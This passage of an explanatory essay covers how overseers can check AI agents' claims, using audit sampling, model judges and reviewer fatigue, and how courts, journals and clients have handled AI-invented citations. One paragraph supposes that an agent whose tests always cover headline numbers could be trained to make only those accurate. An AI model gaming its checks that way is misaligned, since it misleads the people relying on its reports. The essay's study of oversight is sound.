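30 × L ÷ (L + 19)

errors, where 19 is the number of true claims for every false one in the hospital report. As long as L is small compared with 19, doubling it nearly doubles the number of errors found. The next table keeps the detection rate at 70% and raises the false alarm rate:

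| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Claims flagged | Errors found in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.8 | 30 | 7.0 |
| 23% | 3.0 | 51 | 4.1 |
| 35% | 2.0 | 74 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 102 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 140 | 1.5 |

At a ratio of 1.4, as in the debates on technical topics, an overseer would have done better without the flags if getting them took longer than doing about eight checks.

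### What targeted checks miss

An overseer who checks only flagged claims learns almost nothing about the others. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public companies' auditors, addresses this problem in its standard on audit evidence. *AS 1105* allows an auditor to select items that look suspicious or risky, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". In the hospital example, projecting from 7 errors in 30 flagged claims would give an error rate of 23%, when the true rate is 5%.

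Random checks can also turn up errors that nobody thought to ask about and that targeted checks can miss. For example, repeating a question will never expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, and tracing a number to its file will not expose a faulty method. PCAOB inspectors vary which parts of an audit they examine for a similar reason, and they include routine areas they have seldom reviewed. They found deficiencies in 10% to 15% of these areas in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

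Random selection can also discourage carelessness. The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection by risk and the rest at random, to provide "an element of unpredictability" (*Basics of Inspections*). An accounting firm that could predict which audits would be inspected could save its best work for those.

The same could happen with an AI agent if its developer's tests always covered the headline numbers. Training might then make those numbers accurate and leave the rest unreliable. But a random check can't make an agent more careful if the result never reaches it or its developer. The hospital could report errors to the developer, or make contract renewal depend on them.

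Checking a sample of a report's claims does not reveal what the report leaves out, however the overseer chooses the sample. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an equivalent example from accounting, where confirming a company's recorded debts will not uncover unrecorded ones.

### Random and targeted audits in practice

Inspection results for 2023 and 2024 show how much the value of targeting can vary. The PCAOB staff expected to report serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, in these shares of the audits they inspected:

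| Inspection year | Chosen at random | Chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 40% |
| 2024 | 19% | 37% |

If the random selections represent audits in general, dividing the odds of a serious deficiency in the risk-based selections by the odds in the random ones gives the likelihood ratio of a risk-based selection. It was about 1.04 in 2023, when targeting was almost worthless, and about 2.5 in 2024. Some of that change may be chance, since only about a fifth of the selections at the larger firms were random. Without any random selections, the PCAOB would have seen serious deficiencies in 40% and then 37% of its chosen audits, with no way to tell whether it was choosing well.

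Years earlier, Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then the board's chairman, was asking whether random selection would support better inferences about how widespread deficiencies were.

Public debate still centers on rates that come mostly from targeted inspections. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest US firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, and that a fall of that size is very unlikely to be chance. But the PCAOB warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that the audits it selects are not a representative sample, so the fall doesn't show how much the firms' other audits improved.

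The US Internal Revenue Service runs separate programs for random audits and for audits chosen by a risk score. It has examined roughly 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it uses data from those audits to build the risk score. An overseer can likewise use random checks to measure how often a flagging method is right and to improve it.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one program could do both jobs. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random, so the outcome of every possible choice was known. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The researchers then compared the tax each method recovered and how well it estimated the average underpayment:

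| Selection method | Tax recovered | Audits finding under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Random, favoring risky returns | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The method in the last row could select any return but is more likely to select riskier ones. To correct for this when estimating the average, it weights each audited return in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a return with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten returns. This method recovered nearly as much tax as pure targeting. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied about twice as much as those from random audits. A version that recovered $40.5 million reduced that variation to 24.5%.

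A simpler mix, with about a tenth of the selections random and the rest targeted, also worked fairly well. It recovered $41.3 million and cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

These methods correct for how the auditor chose the items, not for errors the auditor overlooks. The IRS adjusts its estimates for underreporting that its examiners missed. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, examiners found only about half of the underreported tax, even when they closely examined random returns. If the hospital's overseer also missed half of the errors, they would find an average of 0.75 errors in 30 random checks instead of 1.5.

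### Claims that would change the decision

The tax figures also show why the size of errors matters as well as their number. Pure targeting found an underpayment of at least $200 in 63.5% of its audits, only 1.35 times the 46.9% rate for random selection. But it recovered 3.4 times as much money, because it selected returns with large errors.

An overseer can likewise rank claims by multiplying the probability that each is false by the harm it would do if false. In the hospital report, a flagged claim has about a 23% chance of being false and an unflagged one about 1.8%, so a flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be wrong. The overseer should still check an unflagged claim first if an error in it would do more than 13 times as much harm.

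Suppose the hospital wants the report to help it decide whether to buy Program B. The program's average error of 4.2 patients a day could determine that decision, so it deserves a full check even if the agent defends it consistently. The year the program's maker was founded could not determine the decision, so it may not need a full check even if the agent withdraws it.

The overseer can find the important claims by asking what they would do differently if each one were false. The answer depends partly on how wrong the claim could be. If Program A's average error is 6.0, a small correction to Program B's average error of 4.2 would leave Program B ahead. But if the agent had swapped the two programs' results, the hospital would buy the wrong one, so the overseer should trace both numbers to their files. Claims that support many others also matter more. For example, a mistake about which dates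 the tests covered could invalidate every comparison in the report.

AS 1105 permits similar choices in financial audits. An auditor can test every item above a certain amount, which verifies much of an account's total value with few checks, or test every item if the account consists of a few large ones. The hospital's overseer could start with the five or so claims on which the purchase depends, then divide the remaining checks between flagged claims and a random sample of the rest. The overseer would need to keep the results for those first claims separate from the random sample's results, because those claims were not chosen at random.

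### How many checks an estimate needs

An overseer may want to know a system's overall error rate, for example to decide whether to keep using it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared what this costs with human checks alone and with help from a model acting as judge. For purely random checks, the number needed is

n = p(1 − p) ÷ s²

where p is the error rate and s is the standard error that the overseer will accept. Multiplying n by the price of one check gives the total cost.

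With an error rate of 5% and a standard error of 2 percentage points, the formula gives

0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 119 checks

At $40 a check, this would cost about $4,750. Halving the standard error to 1 point would take four times as many checks, or 475. The overseer doesn't know p in advance, so they have to start from a guess or a small pilot sample.

The formula assumes a very large set of claims. The hospital report has only 200, so sampling without repeats reduces the required sample to about 75. That is still two and a half times as many claims as the overseer has time to check, so an error rate is usually easier to measure across many reports than within one.

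Choi and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence scores can make the sample more informative. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, sampled at random within each group, and weighted the results by group size. The scores don't have to be accurate for this to work, because the overseer uses them only to form the groups.

In repeated simulations, the researchers used 200 checks to estimate the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of a large set of questions correctly. When they grouped answers by confidence score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. Sampling every group equally raised the error to 4.56 points, because many checks went to small groups and too few to the largest. A simple random sample of 200 would have a calculated standard error of about 2.8 points, so using confidence scores helped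 slightly with proportional sampling but hurt with equal sampling.

### When a model judge saves labor

A model can judge thousands of claims cheaply, but its mistakes distort the result. An overseer can correct for them after measuring the judge's detection rate d and false alarm rate f on claims that people have checked. If the judge flags a share q of all the claims, then

error rate = (q − f) ÷ (d − f)

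Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 12% flags 15% of the hospital's claims. The corrected error rate is (15 − 12) ÷ (70 − 12), or about 5.2%. This estimate depends heavily on the measured false alarm rate. It would be 8.3% if human checks had put that rate at 10%, and 1.8% if they had put it at 14%. Measuring the judge precisely enough may take so many human checks that checking the claims directly would have been easier.

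Choi and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge reduces the number of human checks. In terms of detection and false alarm rates, it is

A < p(1 − p), where A = [((1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) + p√(d(1 − d))) ÷ (d − f)]²

A measures how much uncertainty comes from measuring the judge. It grows quickly when d and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes false claims from true ones. For the judge in the example, A is about 0.33, while p(1 − p) is 0.0475. Measuring this judge well enough for a standard error of 2 points would take about 820 human checks, compared with 119 for direct checking. With the same detection rate, the judge would need a false alarm rate below about 1.8% to require fewer human checks than direct checking.

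The judge can still be useful for finding errors even if it is a poor way to measure how many claims are false. Its flags led an overseer to 7 errors in 30 checks instead of 1.5.

In a test of the condition, eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairings. Only 6 pairings met the condition on a set of text questions, and none did on questions with images. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether using it would reduce human checks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as direct sampling. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time when judging a small Llama model, and using it would have reduced human checks by about 31%.

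High accuracy is misleading here because most claims may be true. A judge that never flagged anything in the hospital report would judge 95% of the claims correctly but miss every error.

The full condition also counts the price of the judge's own work:

(√A + √(rB))² < p(1 − p)

Here r is the price of one model judgment divided by the price of one human check. B is q(1 − q) ÷ (d − f)², which measures the uncertainty from judging a limited number of claims. The acceptable standard error isn't in the formula, so wanting a more precise answer doesn't change which approach is cheaper.

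For the six successful pairings, the judge was cheaper only if a human check cost more than about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pairing. An expert's check would often cost more than that. So for most overseers, the judge's errors are a bigger obstacle than its price, and cheaper models would not fix those errors.

The real savings would probably be smaller. The condition assumes that the overseer has enough true and false claims to measure the judge, but false ones are hard to collect when errors are rare. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items has only 2 defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An overseer can deliberately collect more errors, but then has to weight the results to reflect how rare errors really are. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which are much easier to mark than claims in a report.

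### When the overseer gets tired

All of these calculations assume that the last check is as careful as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with more reviews. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files, and the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

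Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions were then never reviewed. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that extra reviews can let more dangerous actions through, not when they will.

Under the same assumptions, an overseer who made 119 checks in one sitting would fall to the minimum detection rate by the 65th and miss four out of five errors from then on. The estimated error rate would be too low, and the formula for the number of checks would not show this. Spreading the checks over several days would help.

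The overseer should check the claims that could change the decision first, while still fresh. If the random sample always came last, the overseer would miss more of its errors and conclude that unflagged claims were safer than they are. Mixing the random claims with the flagged ones prevents this, and not marking which are which keeps the overseer from checking the unflagged claims less carefully.

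## Disclosure and verification rules in courts, journals and consulting

Judges also have too little time to check everything lawyers file. A brief, which is a lawyer's written argument to the court, may cite dozens of earlier decisions. US courts have tried to keep AI-invented citations out of briefs with rules that require lawyers either to disclose that they used AI or to verify whatever they cite. In 2026 several courts chose verification, and the state courts of New York and Florida opposed mandatory disclosure.

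### The early orders

The early rules followed *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal trial court in northern Texas, issued one of the best-known orders that year. It allowed lawyers to use AI if they certified that a person would check the text, though JURIST's *US appeals court proposes AI restrictions in all court filings* (2023) calls it a ban. The article quotes his reasoning that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law, while the people who program AI do not have to. By November 2023, at least 14 federal trial courts had adopted AI rules, according to LawSites' *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023).

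That month, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule of its own. It would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

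Some individual judges and local courts set their own rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) found no single statewide rule in New York, only orders by individual judges, some of whom required disclosure. The *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* of Florida's Seventh Judicial Circuit required lawyers to state on the face of the document that they had used AI, and to certify that they had checked its citations, quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis.

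### Why two states rejected mandatory disclosure

The Florida Supreme Court replaced these local orders on May 28, 2026. It called them "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork of obligations they had created. It cited no evidence that disclosure had failed to prevent errors.

New York considered disclosure unnecessary because a filer's duties are the same whether or not the filer used AI, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that an advisory committee argued in January that the best remedy was the certification implicit in signing a paper.

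Disclosure also depends on the honesty of people who may have something to hide. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a New York case in which lawyers answered a motion for sanctions with a brief containing even more invented citations. They "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI, then admitted that they had used an AI tool and had not reviewed the brief for accuracy. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a federal prosecutor blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not reveal that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's internal ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

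Courts can't easily catch such concealment with software. Brinsa also describes a Stanford study of civil complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. When the researchers changed one setting on an AI detector, the share of complaints it flagged as AI-written in a sample from Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 10% to about 98%. After adjusting for this problem, they estimated that lawyers there used AI in about a third of their complaints in 2026, up from about 5% in 2024. If that trend continues, AI notices will soon be so common that judges will learn little from them.

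### What the 2026 rules require

| Court | In force from | Applies to | What the filer must ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York state courts (optional model rule) | June 1, 2026 | AI-assisted papers | They contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material |
| Florida state courts | June 15, 2026 | All filings | Legal authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Connecticut state courts | June 23, 2026 | AI-assisted filings | The filer has independently verified all AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence |
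| 10th Circuit | January 2027 | AI-assisted filings | A person has verified every cited authority and quotation |

Florida's amended Rule 2.515 covers everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer. Signers already had to represent that they had read the document and that, to the best of their knowledge, good grounds supported it. The amendment adds a representation about legal authorities that has no "best of knowledge" qualification, so a signer's sincere belief that a case exists doesn't make the representation true. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal. A companion order forbids lower courts from requiring AI disclosure or separate AI certificates, although they may still warn filers about sanctions.

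New York's softer policy states that filers "should not be required" to disclose AI use, and it lets each judge adopt the model rule or no AI rule. In October, the courts added a guide for attorneys. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document that they did.

Connecticut's rule is the broadest because it covers evidence as well as law. Under the new Section 4-9 of the state's court rules, quoted by the legal directory Chambers, a filer who fails to verify AI output can lose the case by nonsuit or default. Both are rulings against a party for breaking the rules, regardless of the merits of its claim.

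The 10th Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted its rule in November 2026. According to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), the court will be able to treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose fines or make the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

Some disclosure rules remain, and others have been proposed. The version that the 10th Circuit proposed in September required the certificate only from filers who had used AI, so signing one would also reveal AI use. New York's policy does not bind federal judges in the state, who can keep their own disclosure orders. New York's legislature may also overrule the state courts. Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* describes a bill that would require a sworn statement with every AI-assisted civil filing, disclosing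 the AI use and certifying that a person had checked the sources.

### A certificate is also a general statement

The statement "I have verified every citation" applies equally to every citation in a brief, as does the disclosure "written with AI," so neither helps a judge choose which ones to look up.

Any benefit from a certificate comes before the judge sees the brief, because the certificate makes the author responsible for checking it, whereas an AI notice leaves the checking to the reader. An author who signs without checking can be punished. A certificate could save the overseer a lot of time, but only if the author checks each item.

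*Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal decided in July 2026, shows how a general assurance can fail. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The plaintiff's lawyer, Floyd, told the court that his office had "protocols requiring human verification of all outputs using primary sources", but his brief contained invented quotations on important points. He had added them during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already checked them.

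The court held that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked everything, because the state bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output. It cited *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an earlier California decision under which lawyers must read the authorities they cite. Floyd had also waited more than three months to correct the errors after his opponents pointed them out. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

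The kind of documentation that New York's guide reportedly requires might have prevented the misunderstanding. A list showing who had opened each cited case and when would have had blanks beside Floyd's late additions. A judge can also test such a list more easily than a certificate, by picking one citation and asking what the decision held.

The court's reasoning suggests that a citation deserves an early check if it fits an argument perfectly and earlier searches missed it. The AI-supplied quotations stated exactly the proposition Floyd wanted to establish, although he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue in the trial court. The judges thought this should have been a red flag. A lawyer named Amarsingh gave a similar account to the 10th Circuit after citing seven nonexistent cases. According to Colorado Politics (2026), she had made an argument and asked ChatGPT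 for a 10th Circuit case to support it. ChatGPT produced a plausible name and an invented holding.

The penalties are often small compared with the cost of checking. If reading each of 40 decisions takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 10 hours. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, that costs $3,000, twice what Floyd paid. A lawyer who considered only the fine might skip the checking, especially if getting caught seemed unlikely. Other fines have been somewhat larger. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defense lawyer $5,000 over AI errors in a murder appeal, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*.

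Harm to a lawyer's reputation and risk to the client's case are probably stronger deterrents. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected a self-represented woman's appeal and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it. Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* reports that her brief cited eleven nonexistent decisions and misrepresented real ones.

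### Real cases with false descriptions

A citation to a court decision can go wrong in three ways, each requiring a different check. The decision may not exist, which a database search will reveal. It may exist but not contain the quoted words, which a search of its text will reveal. Or it may not support the statement that cites it, which someone can find out only by reading and understanding the decision.

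In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a legal-fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer corrected only the error that a text search would find. According to Brinsa, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, acknowledged that he had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

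The correction arguably made the remaining errors harder to find. A reader of the original brief could search a decision for the quoted sentence and see that it was missing. The new version made the same claim as a paraphrase of a real case, so a reader could find the case but had no quotation to look up. When the defendants objected, Rollo insisted that the authorities were real, which was true but did not answer the objection.

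Rollo was familiar with the risks. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of the AI search tool he had used. The firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. But a policy and a training record, like a certificate, don't show that anyone read a particular case. Rollo had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck them. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered him to pay $2,500 and excused the firm because of its safeguards.

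The 2026 rules do not clearly cover this kind of error. Under New York's model rule, filers should exclude "fabricated or fictitious" content, but the cases in Rollo's corrected brief were neither. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could mean that the case supports the statement, or only that its name, date and page number are right. The Seventh Judicial Circuit's order, since replaced, was clearer because it expressly covered paraphrases and legal analysis. The 10th Circuit's proposal also covered legal analysis, but Henderson describes the final rule as covering authorities and quotations.

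Older duties fill some of the gap. People who sign court filings in Florida must still have good grounds for what they file, and California's courts expect a lawyer to read a decision to check that it supports the point. A New York bill from November 2026 addresses the problem directly, but only for judges. According to Brinsa, the bill would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority in a ruling, including a materially false description of a real decision.

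### Why reported cases fell in 2026

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have identified material invented by AI in filings. In June 2026, it listed more than 1,500 cases worldwide, 54 of them in Florida (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). Henderson reported in November that the number of cases had fallen during the year, and that Charlotin attributes the drop to greater awareness of the problem and better language models.

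The new rules probably did not cause much of the fall. The rules in New York, Florida and Connecticut took effect in June, and the 10th Circuit's had not yet started. A court may take months to rule on a faulty brief, as happened in *Leiske*, so many of the 2026 decisions must concern briefs that lawyers filed before any of these rules applied. The rules also cover only three states and one federal appeals court, while the database is worldwide.

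Charlotin's explanation is plausible but untested. It fits the Stanford estimates, which suggest that lawyers in at least one county were using AI more often while the number of reported cases fell. However, publicity about sanctions and new rules also raises awareness, so the two explanations overlap.

The database also includes only the errors that courts notice and write about. Better models may invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, and judges are less likely to catch those misdescriptions. The count could then fall faster than the number of errors. A fairer test of Florida's rule would take random briefs from before and after June 2026, in Florida and in a similar state without such a rule. Lawyers could read every decision the briefs cite and compare how the error rate changed in each state.

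### Journals and conferences

Most academic journals have relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, but few comply. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Signs of AI writing increased about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found explicit disclosures in only 76.

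That is 0.1% of the papers, but the compliance rate is somewhat higher because not every author used AI. If a fifth had, the 76 disclosures would be about 0.5% of the papers that needed one. Some journals also exempt minor language editing. Even so, a reader could conclude almost nothing about AI use from a missing statement.

Asking authors directly whether they used AI seems to help, though not enough. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the association had run detection software on its submissions and found that fewer than a quarter of the authors who appeared to have used AI had disclosed it. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, which can vary greatly with its settings, as it did in the Stanford study.

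A check of individual citations exposed invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, announced in January 2026 that it had scanned 4,841 accepted papers. Its program looked for each reference online and flagged those it couldn't match to a real publication. People then examined the flagged references and confirmed 100 invented citations across about 50 papers.

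An AI-use statement would probably not have directed reviewers to these papers. The conference asked authors to describe AI use only when it was an important part of their methods, so an author who used a chatbot to tidy the bibliography did not have to disclose it. A program, however, can look up thousands of references without taking any reviewer time.

About 1% of the papers contained a reference confirmed to be invented. The conference's organizers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, which is fair, since a false citation may support only a remark in the introduction. But the scan could not detect false descriptions of real references, like those in the corrected *Leiske* brief.

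### Consulting reports

A consulting client usually has no court rule or peer reviewer to rely on. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The 237-page review, which the department published in July 2025, did not mention that Deloitte had used generative AI.

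Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors, up to 20 of them, including a misreported court case and an invented quotation from a judge. He told the Associated Press that the first one he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. Rudge knew the field and the people in it, so he could pick out a suspicious citation without checking the whole list.

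In early October, after Rudge had taken his findings to the press, the department posted a revised version that removed the false references and quotation and disclosed for the first time the use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. A disclosure in July might have led somebody at the department to look up the references before publication.

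The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less reassured, because in some places Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original statement had not been based on any particular source. An author who adds a source afterward is looking for support for a conclusion already reached. To test the conclusion, a client would have to ask what evidence the consultants had when they wrote it.

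A similar case followed in Canada in November 2025. *The Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. A researcher named as an author of one cited paper confirmed that it did not exist. Deloitte said that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and that the corrections did not affect the plan's findings. Asking a supposed author takes one email, and the reporters did not rely on an AI model to confirm the source, as the lawyers in *Mata* had.
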